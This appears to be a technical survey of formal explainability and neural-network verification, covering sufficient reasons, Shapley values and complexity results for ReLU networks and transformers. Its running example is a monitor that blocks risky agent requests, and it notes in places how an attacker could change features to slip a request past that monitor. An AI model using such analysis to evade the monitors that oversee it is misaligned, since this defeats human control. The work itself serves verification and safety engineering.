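Many neural networks are too large to compile, but we can still prove that an explanation of a single decision is correct. The field that computes such explanations is *formal explainability*. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces it to two teams that worked independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche compiled classifiers into decision diagrams. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used automated reasoning programs to answer questions about a model without compiling it. Katz, Bassan and others later used neural network verifiers in the same way.

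Both teams wanted an alternative to heuristic methods, which estimate an explanation from a sample of the model's behaviour. Marques-Silva objects that popular heuristic explanations are often logically unsound, and mentions one that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one. "The request used administrator rights" would be unsound in the same way as an explanation of why the monitor blocks $e = (1,1,1,0)$, because the monitor allows $(1,0,0,0)$, which also used administrator rights.

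Marques-Silva argues that even decision trees need formal explanations, because the path to a leaf can contain any number of unnecessary tests. On the request $(1,0,0,1)$, the monitor's tree tests all four features before it blocks, although administrator rights and a network connection alone guarantee the block. If a monitor with 400 features blocked every request that had administrator rights and at least one other feature, some paths in its tree would contain 400 tests, but two features would explain any block.

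### One verifier call per feature

The standard algorithm for finding sufficient reasons is the deletion method used earlier on decision trees. It starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. It works on any model that has a *verifier*, a program that decides whether the remaining fixed features still guarantee the output. For the monitor and $e$, the verifier only has to check whether the lowest possible score is at least 3.

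| Feature tested | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 2 | Keep $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_1, x_3, x_4$ | 3 | Drop $x_2$ |
| $x_3$ | $x_1, x_4$ | 2 | Keep $x_3$ |
| $x_4$ | $x_1, x_3$ | 3 | Drop $x_4$ |

The algorithm returns $\{x_1, x_3\}$ after four calls, one per feature. It never has to test a feature twice, because if the output can change when $x_1$ is free, it can still change when $x_1$ and other features are free. Testing the features in the opposite order gives $\{x_1, x_2\}$, the only other sufficient reason for $e$ from which no feature can be dropped.

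Such a set is *subset-minimal*, but it need not be the smallest. Suppose a monitor blocks a request if $x_1$ is present or if all of $x_2$ to $x_{400}$ are present, and a request has all 400 features. If the algorithm tests $x_1$ first, it drops $x_1$ and then has to keep the other 399 features, even though $x_1$ alone is a sufficient reason. A good order tests the least important features first, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that the purpose of the explanation is to find out which features are important.

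### Sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other

The deletion method also finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free, fixes them one at a time, and keeps a feature fixed if the features that are still free can change the output. On $e$, fixing $x_1$ first gives $\{x_2, x_3\}$, and fixing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ first gives $\{x_1\}$, the only other contrastive explanation.

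Each list can be computed from the other. A set of features *hits* another set if they share a feature. The smallest-by-inclusion sets that hit both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$ are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, which are the two sufficient reasons. Conversely, the smallest-by-inclusion sets that hit both sufficient reasons are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

This *hitting-set duality* holds for every model. If a set $S$ misses some contrastive explanation, fixing only $S$ leaves all of that explanation's features free, so the output can change and $S$ is not sufficient. Conversely, if $S$ is not sufficient, some change to the features outside $S$ alters the output, so $S$ misses a contrastive explanation. Huang and colleagues attribute the idea to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults, and use it to list both kinds of explanation for compiled circuits, with one call to an NP oracle per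 explanation.

Duality also gives a way to find the smallest sufficient reason. The algorithm keeps a list of known contrastive explanations, picks a smallest set that hits them all, and asks the verifier whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the algorithm uses the verifier's counterexample to find a new contrastive explanation and adds it to the list. On $e$, the empty set is not sufficient and yields the contrastive explanation $\{x_1\}$. The algorithm then tries the set $\{x_1\}$, which is not sufficient either and yields $\{x_2, x_3\}$. The next set it tries, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, is sufficient. No smaller set could be, because every sufficient reason has to hit both explanations on the list. In the worst case, the algorithm takes exponentially many rounds.

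### Shapley values

Many people prefer a score for each feature to a set of features. Shapley values give such scores by averaging the effect of revealing a feature over all orders. For a model $f$ with $n$ features and an input $x$, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that agree with $x$ on $S$. The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, but it can be simplified if the features are independent. Reveal each of the other features with probability $p$ and draw the rest at random. Let $D_i(p)$ be the amount by which the average output then rises when feature $i$ is also revealed. The value $\phi_i$ is the average of $D_i(p)$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, because the fraction in the formula equals $\int_0^1 p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|-1}\,dp$.

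Take the request $x = (1,1,0,0)$, which the monitor blocks with a score of 3, and suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely. Feature $x_2$ is 1 with probability $\frac{1+p}{2}$, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are each 1 with probability $\frac{1-p}{2}$. With administrator rights, the monitor allows the request only if the other three features are absent, which has probability $\frac{(1-p)(1+p)^2}{8}$. Without them, it blocks only if all three are present, which has probability $\frac{(1+p)(1-p)^2}{8}$. Hiding $x_1$ averages these two cases, so revealing it raises the share of blocked requests by

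$$D_1(p) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{(1-p)(1+p)^2}{8} - \frac{(1+p)(1-p)^2}{8}\right) = \frac{3+p^2}{8}.$$

The other features work in the same way.

| Feature | Value | $D_i(p)$ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, administrator rights | 1 | $(3+p^2)/8$ | 5/12 |
| $x_2$, deletion | 1 | $(1+3p^2)/8$ | 1/4 |
| $x_3$, outside access | 0 | $-(1-p^2)/8$ | −1/12 |
| $x_4$, network | 0 | $-(1-p^2)/8$ | −1/12 |

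The four values add up to 1/2. Shapley values always add up to the output on $x$, here 1, minus the average output, so the average output is 1/2 and the monitor blocks 8 of its 16 inputs. An algorithm that computes Shapley values can therefore also count blocked inputs, and computing the values is #P-hard for any model class where this counting is #P-hard.

Counting is also enough to compute Shapley values, as long as the features may have unequal probabilities. $D_i(p)$ is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so its values at $n$ different choices of $p$ determine it, and each value takes two weighted counts. A d-DNNF is a compiled circuit that gives an exact count in one pass, so with 400 features each Shapley value takes 800 passes. A ReLU network can't be counted this way unless someone manages to compile it into such a circuit. *Additive Models Explained* describes how the amount of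 computation depends on the model and its output.

| Model | Output is a number | Output is a yes/no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, few values per feature | P | #P-complete, but polynomial if the weights are small whole numbers |
| Additive model made of splines, real-valued features | P | #P-complete |
| Additive model made of neural networks, real-valued features | #P-complete | #P-complete |
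| Ordinary neural network | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For an ordinary neural network with a yes/no output, small whole-number weights do not help.

Even exact Shapley values can mislead a user about which features settled a decision. For the request $(1,1,0,0)$, the only subset-minimal sufficient reason is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, yet $x_3$ and $x_4$ have nonzero scores. An irrelevant feature, one that belongs to no subset-minimal sufficient reason, can even have the largest score in absolute value. Suppose a different monitor allows a request if the request does not use the network or if three managers have all approved it. For a request that uses the network and has all three approvals, the approvals together form the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. Each approval has a Shapley value of 15/64, but network use has a value of −17/64, so it ranks first by absolute value.

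The negative score is correct because using the network does make a request less likely to be allowed when the approvals are unknown. But a Shapley value describes a feature's average effect over many inputs, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could change a particular decision by altering the other features. That requires a sufficient reason, which is a set of features whose values in that input guarantee the output.

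### How far exact methods reach on neural networks

Marques-Silva argues that computationally hard problems can still be feasible in practice. SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and formal explanations of random forests can take less time to compute than heuristic ones. Formal explanations of neural networks have been harder to compute, partly because a single verifier call can take exponential time in the worst case.

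To make the calls easier, researchers usually let each free feature change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ instead of letting it take any value. If an image's brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a free black pixel can turn dark grey but not white, so the explanation guarantees nothing about an image with an extra pen stroke.

One way to save time is to work on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) merges neurons that behave alike and replaces each exact output with a range guaranteed to contain the original. Any set of features that is sufficient for the merged network is then sufficient for the original network. If sufficiency can't be proved or ruled out on the merged network, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and retries. This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on the MNIST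 handwritten digits, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs.

Bassan and colleagues also used their verifier to check two heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of either method's explanations were sufficient on any dataset. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figures were 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS.

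Another way to save time is to free many features with one calculation. Testing the features separately is not enough for this. On $e$, the monitor still blocks if $x_2$ alone is free or if $x_3$ alone is free, but not if both are. Boumazouza and colleagues solve this by bounding the network with linear functions. For each rival class $i$, the verifier computes an upper bound on how far that class can get ahead of the predicted one. The bound consists of a base value $b_i$ and a largest possible contribution $c_{i,j}$ from each free feature $j$. Freeing a set $A$ is safe if

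$$\max_i \Bigl(b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{i,j}\Bigr) \leq 0.$$

The algorithm frees features in order of increasing contribution until the bound allows no more, much as one sorts the features of a perceptron. It then recomputes the bounds for the smaller set of possible changes. The new bounds are tighter and often allow the algorithm to free more features.

On one traffic-sign network, this method found explanations with an average of 322 features in 7.4 seconds. VeriX+, the strongest earlier program, took 185 seconds and averaged 338 features. On another traffic-sign network, the new method's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+, with 333 features against 313. For a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. The new method freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but the linear bounds are too loose to show that the other 548 are all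 necessary.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) computed explanations for networks with up to about 230,000 ReLU units. At this size, many verifier calls time out. The deletion method has to keep each feature whose call timed out, so the final explanation mixes necessary features with undecided ones. For the largest network, the standard explanation of a CIFAR-10 image took an average of 7.1 hours and contained 731 pixels, all of them kept because of timeouts.

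De Palma and colleagues therefore report undecided features separately and leave them free in later tests. Counterexamples are easier to find when more features may change, so the average time fell to 1.8 hours, and the verifier found counterexamples for 467 of the 733 pixels in the new explanations. These counterexamples are weaker evidence that a pixel matters than those from the ordinary method, because the undecided pixels that changed with it might have altered the output on their own.

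| Work | Network | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues | MNIST, 20 hidden units | 0.05 | 224 of 784 | 14 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | CIFAR-10, two residual blocks | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, about 25,000 ReLU units | 0.25 | 255 of 784 | 10 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, about 25,000 ReLU units | 8/255 | 462 of 1,024 | 19 minutes |
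| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, about 230,000 ReLU units | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | CIFAR-10, about 230,000 ReLU units | 16/255 | 733 of 1,024 | 1.8 hours |

The rows differ in how much a pixel may change, so the sizes are not directly comparable. The last two rows also average only three images each. All of the explanations are large. An explanation that lists 733 of an image's 1,024 pixels gives a person little insight into why the network chose its answer, and De Palma and colleagues describe one of the standard explanations as too large to be meaningful. The guarantee still has some value for a safety engineer, since it proves that small changes to the other 291 pixels cannot alter the output.

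### Models built for short explanations

Sufficient reasons can be much shorter if the model has a helpful structure. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied how to find the smallest sufficient reason for additive models whose components are neural networks. Computing a component's lowest value is hard in the worst case, but in practice the components are small, and a verifier can handle them separately and in parallel.

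The algorithm narrows down how far each feature's contribution can fall and stops as soon as it can rank the features. Swapping a fixed feature for a higher-ranked one never lowers the guaranteed score, so some smallest sufficient reason consists of the top-ranked features. A binary search then finds how many are needed. With 400 features, the search takes about nine calls on the whole model, while the deletion method takes 400.

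On breast cancer data, Bassan and colleagues' algorithm found explanations averaging 4.0 features in 36 seconds, while the deletion method took more than ten minutes and returned more than 16 features. On home-equity loan applications, their algorithm was slower than deletion in a fixed order (318 seconds compared with 146), but its explanations had 5.6 features instead of 15.6.

People usually interpret these models by plotting each component at sampled points. Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but a verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on credit data and 25% on the loan applications. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, which is enough to make an explanation wrong.

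A network can also learn to give short reasons itself. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, trained networks with a second output that assigns each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features above 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network runs again on an input that keeps only those features and has other values everywhere else. The training minimizes

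$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}},$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalizes wrong predictions, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalizes a different prediction on the second run, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalizes large explanations. A larger $\xi$ gives shorter explanations that are less often sufficient.

The explanations take almost no computation and are very short. On MNIST they contained 1.4% of the pixels, about 11 out of 784, and accuracy rose slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they contained 0.5% of the pixels and accuracy fell by 4.7%. Bassan and colleagues tested the explanations with an automated attack that searched for small changes to the other pixels. The prediction stayed the same for 99% of the MNIST explanations but only 81% of the ImageNet ones.

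A failed attack does not prove that an explanation is sufficient. A test based on such attacks rated 97.5% of Anchors explanations on MNIST as sufficient, whereas the verifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* confirmed only 25%. The two experiments used different networks, so the choice of test may not explain the whole gap. If a network is small enough to verify, the two approaches could be combined by having the network generate an explanation and the verifier check it, which takes only one verifier call.

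### Allowing a small chance of error

Another reply to the complaint about size is to weaken the guarantee itself. A set $S$ is a *probabilistic sufficient reason* for $x$ if

$$\Pr_z\bigl[M(z) = M(x) \mid z \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } S\bigr] \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $z$ is a random input and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error. If all inputs are equally likely, the monitor blocks 7 of the 8 requests with administrator rights. With $\delta = 1/8$, administrator rights alone are therefore a probabilistic sufficient reason for blocking $e$, while an ordinary sufficient reason needs two features. The answer depends on the distribution. At the rates assumed earlier for the probabilistic circuit (50% for deletion, 20% for outside access and 30% for the network), the monitor blocks only 72% of the requests with administrator rights.

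The relaxed definition also makes the deletion method unreliable, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. The monitor blocks 3/4 of requests with administrator rights and no network connection, a smaller share than with administrator rights alone. Suppose the algorithm tests the features of $e$ in the order $x_2, x_3, x_4, x_1$ with $\delta = 1/8$. It drops $x_2$, keeps $x_3$ because $\{x_1, x_4\}$ reaches only 3/4, drops $x_4$ and keeps $x_1$. The result is $\{x_1, x_3\}$, although $x_3$ became unnecessary once the algorithm dropped $x_4$. The algorithm may therefore need to retest features it kept earlier.

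Checking one set exactly now requires counting, which is harder than verification. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest probabilistic sufficient reason for a ReLU network is hard for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve with an oracle for questions such as "do most inputs receive output 1?" Even finding a set at most $n^{1-\epsilon}$ times as large as the smallest one is NP-hard for any $\epsilon > 0$, and such a loose guarantee is hardly better than returning every feature.

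The relaxation saves time only if estimates are acceptable. About 18,500 random inputs are enough to estimate the probability for one set to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. Such estimates are useful for explaining ordinary decisions. For a safety query, an error rate of one percentage point may be far too high, and an attacker who can choose the remaining features will look for inputs on which the explanation fails.

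## Proving safety properties of neural networks and why it is hard

Methods for finding provably correct explanations call a verifier many times. A single call can also answer a safety query directly. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe an early verifier for ReLU networks, which they tested on 45 prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network takes as input the speed and course of an unmanned aircraft and of any aircraft nearby, and outputs advice on whether to turn. The verifier proved, among other properties, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Testing could not have established this, because speeds and courses are real numbers and no test set covers them all.

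The hardness results for ReLU networks in earlier sections are for yes/no features. Verification stays hard with real-valued inputs, because a few ReLU units can force each input to behave like a yes/no feature. Other problems often become easier with real-valued inputs. For example, deciding whether some yes/no values satisfy a list of linear inequalities is NP-complete, but with real values the same question is *linear programming*, which can be solved in polynomial time.

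### Checking one pattern of active units

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, state the problem as follows. The question is whether a network $N$ has an input $x$ for which

$$\varphi_{\text{in}}(x) \wedge \varphi_{\text{out}}(N(x)),$$

where both conditions are lists of linear inequalities. If $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ describes the unsafe outputs, the network is safe when the answer is no. Finding an unsafe input is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete.

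To see why the problem is in NP, suppose the monitor's features are now scores between 0 and 1 from four detectors. Written as a network, the monitor has one hidden unit, $h = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 2)$, and blocks a request when $h \geq 1$. The safety query sets $x_2 = x_3 = 1$, which leaves $h = \mathrm{relu}(2x_1 + x_4)$. There are two cases:

- If the unit is active, $h$ equals $2x_1 + x_4$, and the request gets through when $2x_1 + x_4 < 1$. The scores $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_4 = 0.2$ satisfy this.
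- If the unit is inactive, $2x_1 + x_4 \leq 0$ and $h = 0$, so the request gets through. Only $x_1 = x_4 = 0$ satisfies this.

Each case contains only linear inequalities, so linear programming can solve it. In a larger network, specifying which units are active reduces the whole query to one linear program. If that program has a solution, the list of active units is a short proof that an unsafe input exists.

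Katz and colleagues proposed the unsafe input itself as the short proof. Sälzer and Lange point out that this argument is incomplete because it doesn't limit how many digits the input might need. The missing limit follows from linear programming, which guarantees that if an unsafe input exists, there is also one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the problem.

With $r$ ReLU units, there are at most $2^r$ patterns to check, so verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of units. This is useful for ten units, which give at most 1,024 linear programs, but each of the aircraft networks has 300 units and up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Verifiers such as Reluplex try to rule out most patterns without checking them one by one.

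### Turning a formula into a network

The proof that verification is hard starts from 3-SAT. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. An input of 0.5 has no meaning in the formula, so the network has to penalize such values. It computes the *gap*

$$x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1).$$

Up to $x = 0.5$, the relu is 0, so the gap is $x$. Above 0.5, the gap is $x - (2x - 1) = 1 - x$. Between 0 and 1, the gap is therefore the distance from $x$ to the nearer endpoint, and it is zero only at the endpoints.

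Another unit measures how far the input violates each clause. For "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", it computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(1 - a - b - (1 - c)) = \mathrm{relu}(c - a - b).$$

A clause's penalty is 1 if all three of its parts are false, and 0 if at least one is true. The network outputs the sum of all the gaps and all the clause penalties. This sum is 0 only when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so the network outputs 0 on some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

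In the formula "($a$ or $b$ or not $c$) and (not $a$ or not $b$ or $c$)", the penalty for the second clause is $\mathrm{relu}(a + b - c - 1)$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum of gaps | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

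The first row gives a satisfying assignment. The fourth row starts from the bad assignment in the second row and moves two inputs slightly. This lowers the clause penalty by 0.3 but raises the gaps by the same amount, so the output stays at 1.

Moving inputs away from 0 and 1 lowers the penalty of a violated clause by at most the total distance moved and raises the gaps by exactly that distance. So if no assignment satisfies the formula, the output never falls below 1. A verifier that tolerates small errors faces the same difficulty, because it must still distinguish a minimum of 0 from a minimum of at least 1.

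The last row shows why the gaps are necessary. With every input at 0.5, each clause gets $\mathrm{relu}(1 - 1.5) = 0$, so without the gaps every formula would seem satisfiable. The original proof by Katz and colleagues used a different term to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange found that this term allows every value between 0 and 1. The original construction therefore fails on unsatisfiable formulas. A later version by Katz and colleagues fixed the mistake, and the theorem is correct.

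For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the network needs only $2n + m$ units, all in one hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange use an equivalent network to prove that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. They also prove that it stays hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number. Rounding the weights to a few values therefore does not by itself make verification tractable.

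### Networks with few inputs or few layers

The network for a formula needs one input per variable, so a limit on the number of inputs could still help. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a line in the input plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. Within each region, the same units stay active, so the network is a linear function. A verifier therefore needs to solve at most 5,051 linear programs, although 100 units have about $10^{30}$ activation patterns in principle.

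With ten inputs, the limit rises to about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ regions. More layers also add regions, because each hidden layer can split the existing regions again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program in each. For a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers including the output layer, and at most $n$ units per layer, the algorithm takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps times a polynomial in the size of the network.

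This is polynomial for any fixed $d$ and $\ell$, but the exponent grows with both. Froese and colleagues prove that even with a single hidden layer, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[1]-hard with respect to $d$, so a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm with $d$ as the parameter is unlikely to exist. The proof reduces from a version of the clique problem in which every node has one of $k$ colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour.

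The reduction has to keep the number of inputs small, so it cannot give each node its own input. Instead, it gives each colour one input, whose value names the chosen node. Suppose the red nodes have the labels 1 and 2, the green nodes 4 and 8, and the blue nodes 13 and 21. For each label $w$, the network adds a narrow spike of height 1 to its output when the input for that colour is close to $w$:

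$$\mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)+1) - \mathrm{relu}(16(x-w)) + \mathrm{relu}(8(x-w)-1).$$

For each edge, it adds another spike when the two inputs add up to the same total as the edge's two labels. The labels come from a *Sidon set*, a set of numbers in which every pair has a different sum, so a sum of 5 can only come from nodes 1 and 4. If nodes 1, 4 and 13 are all connected, the input $(1, 4, 13)$ gets three node spikes and three edge spikes, for a total of 6. If the graph has no suitable clique, at least one of the six parts is zero for every input, and the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 therefore gives an output that is positive for some input exactly when the clique exists.

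A search for ten connected nodes among 1,000 thus becomes a query about a network with only ten inputs. Froese and colleagues also conclude that listing the regions is essentially the fastest method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT on $n$ variables needs time exponential in $n$. The W[1]-hardness result does not rely on that hypothesis.

Extra layers let the network compute more complicated formulas from the chosen nodes. For $\ell$ layers, the query is hard for W[$\ell-1$], a class in the sequence W[1], W[2], and so on, where each class is probably larger than the one before. The following table gives the results for four queries, with the number of inputs as the parameter.

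| Query | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever positive? | W[1]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Do two different inputs ever give the same output? | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Is the output ever nonzero? | P | W[1]-hard |
| Is the output a convex function of the inputs? | P | W[1]-hard |

The second row covers whether a network is *injective*. This matters for safety when a monitor reads only another network's internal values, because it cannot tell apart two requests that produce the same values. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide injectivity in time $(d+1)^d$ multiplied by a polynomial, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For five inputs the first factor is 7,776, however many units the network has.

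A second hidden layer removes this advantage. Let $f$ be a network with one hidden layer, and add an input $t$. The larger network outputs $x$ unchanged together with

$$t - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(t) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(t - f(x)).$$

If $f(x)$ is positive, this function of $t$ rises until $t = 0$, falls until $t = f(x)$ and then rises again, so it takes some values more than once. If $f(x)$ is zero or negative, it always rises. The larger network is therefore injective exactly when $f$ is never positive, and deciding whether this holds is already W[1]-hard.

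If FPT and W[1] differ, networks with one hidden layer are strictly more c-interpretable, in the parameterized sense, than networks with two for the last three queries in the table. This is a much finer comparison than the one Barceló and colleagues could make between 6 and 36 layers. The first query, however, might be just as hard with one hidden layer as with two, because the best known upper bound for one hidden layer is W[P], which contains every level of the sequence.

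If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single real-valued input. The input can encode ten choices among 1,000 nodes as one 30-digit number, and successive layers can extract the choices one at a time. A small input dimension therefore helps only if the network is also shallow.

Froese and colleagues prove similar results for the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change in its input. If the constant is 4 and a request scores 2 above the blocking threshold, no change smaller than 0.5 can bring it below the threshold. Even approximating this constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

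The constant is easier to compute for *input-convex* networks, in which every weight after the first layer is zero or positive. If a change is measured by the sum of the changes to all the inputs, computing the constant takes polynomial time. If it is measured by the largest change to any one input, as is common for images, the time grows as $2^d$. The monitor written as a network is input-convex, which also makes its safety query easy. Finding the lowest score of such a network under linear constraints is a single linear program, because raising a hidden unit's value cannot lower the score. A company that has not yet trained its monitor could therefore choose this architecture, although it cannot represent some functions.

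### Counting the unsafe inputs

A verifier stops at the first unsafe input it finds, but the number of unsafe inputs may also matter. *Quantitative verification* computes this number, or the unsafe inputs' share of the allowed set. The network built from a formula outputs 0 on the formula's satisfying assignments and on no other inputs. In the example, only $(0,0,1)$ violates the first clause and only $(1,1,0)$ violates the second, so six of the eight assignments give 0. Counting the inputs with output 0 is therefore as hard as counting satisfying assignments. The problem is #P-hard even for real-valued inputs and one hidden layer.

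Six points have no volume, so the unsafe share of the whole cube of inputs is zero in this example. But an extra layer with a very steep ramp at 0.5 can round almost every input to 0 or 1, so that each assignment accounts for almost exactly one eighth of the cube. If an output below 0.5 counts as unsafe, the unsafe share is then almost exactly 6/8. With a steep enough ramp, one could recover the number of satisfying assignments from the exact share, so computing the share exactly is #P-hard too.

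Random sampling estimates a large unsafe share well but is little help with a very small one. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, the unsafe share is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A million random tests would almost certainly find no unsafe inputs and show only that the share is probably below three in a million. For networks with few inputs and few layers, an algorithm can list the linear regions and add up their unsafe volumes.

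### Models that read text of any length

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. A language model can read texts of different lengths, and theorists often study it with no limit on length. The simplest query is then whether the model accepts any text at all, which is called *satisfiability*. If "accept" means that a monitor lets a command through, and we consider only commands that delete files outside the agent's folder, this is the monitor's safety query again.

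A *transformer* processes all positions of a text in layers. In each layer, *attention heads* use scores to choose what information each position receives from other positions. An *encoder* reads the text and produces an output without writing any text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that satisfiability is *undecidable* for a broad class of encoders, which means that no algorithm, however long it runs, gives the correct answer for all of them.

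The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be side by side in a row and which may follow each other in a column, the task is to fill a triangle whose rows have one tile, two tiles, three tiles and so on. The first and last tiles are fixed, and the triangle can be any size. No algorithm can decide in general whether this is possible, because a row can represent a computer's memory at one moment and the rules can force the next row to represent it at the next moment. Deciding whether a tiling exists would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

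A text can list the tiles row by row, and an encoder with four layers can check it:

1. The first two layers work out the row and column of each tile from its position in the text.
2. In the third layer, one attention head compares each tile with the next one in its row, and another compares it with the tile in the same column of the next row. For example, the second tile in the text begins the row of two, so the head compares it with the fourth tile, which begins the row of three.
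3. The fourth layer accepts the text if every check succeeded.

The encoder accepts some text exactly when a tiling exists. Even for a small encoder, the shortest tiling can be enormous, and no computable function of the encoder's size bounds its length. Satisfiability remains undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The proof uses *hardmax* attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score. It does not establish whether satisfiability is also undecidable with the *softmax* attention in ordinary language models, which gives every position some weight.

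*State space models* are an alternative to transformers that read one token at a time and update a hidden state,

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ represents the current token. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that their satisfiability problem is undecidable as well. Their proof uses a *Minsky machine*, a very simple computer with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Minsky machine reaches its final state.

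Each token in the text represents one step of the machine, and the hidden state stores the counters and updates them by adding 1 or −1. If the text contains two increases, two decreases and a test for zero, in that order, the counter goes through 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the test passes. With only one decrease, the counter is still at 1 during the test, and the model rejects the text. The model accepts at least one text if and only if the machine reaches its final state.

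### Limited length and limited precision

Limiting either the length of the text or the number of bits per value makes satisfiability decidable. The complexity depends on how we measure the limit. If running time may grow with the maximum length $n$, a text of length $n$ is a short proof and the problem is in NP. If the algorithm instead receives $n$ written in digits, the text can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. For example, a limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write.

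That version belongs to *NEXPTIME*, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. *PSPACE* contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and *EXPSPACE* contains those solvable with exponential memory. The state space models in the table have updates $A(x_t)$ that depend on the token and act on each coordinate of the hidden state separately.

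| Restriction | Transformer encoders | State space models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits grow with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Length at most $n$, time measured against $n$ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length at most $n$, time measured against the digits of $n$ | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard | PSPACE-complete |

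With a fixed number of bits, a state space model has finitely many hidden states. An algorithm can guess a text one token at a time and store only the current hidden state, which takes polynomial memory. For transformers, Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is in NEXPTIME if the model marks positions with a repeating pattern. When such a model accepts an extremely long text, some stretch of the text does not affect the limited-precision calculation, so removing that stretch leaves a shorter text that the model still accepts. The NEXPTIME-hardness result in the table allows arbitrary ways of marking positions.

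Many language models also use *masks*, which let each position attend only to earlier ones. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for masked transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position, even with a fixed number of bits. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts, as a company might want to do before replacing a monitor, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

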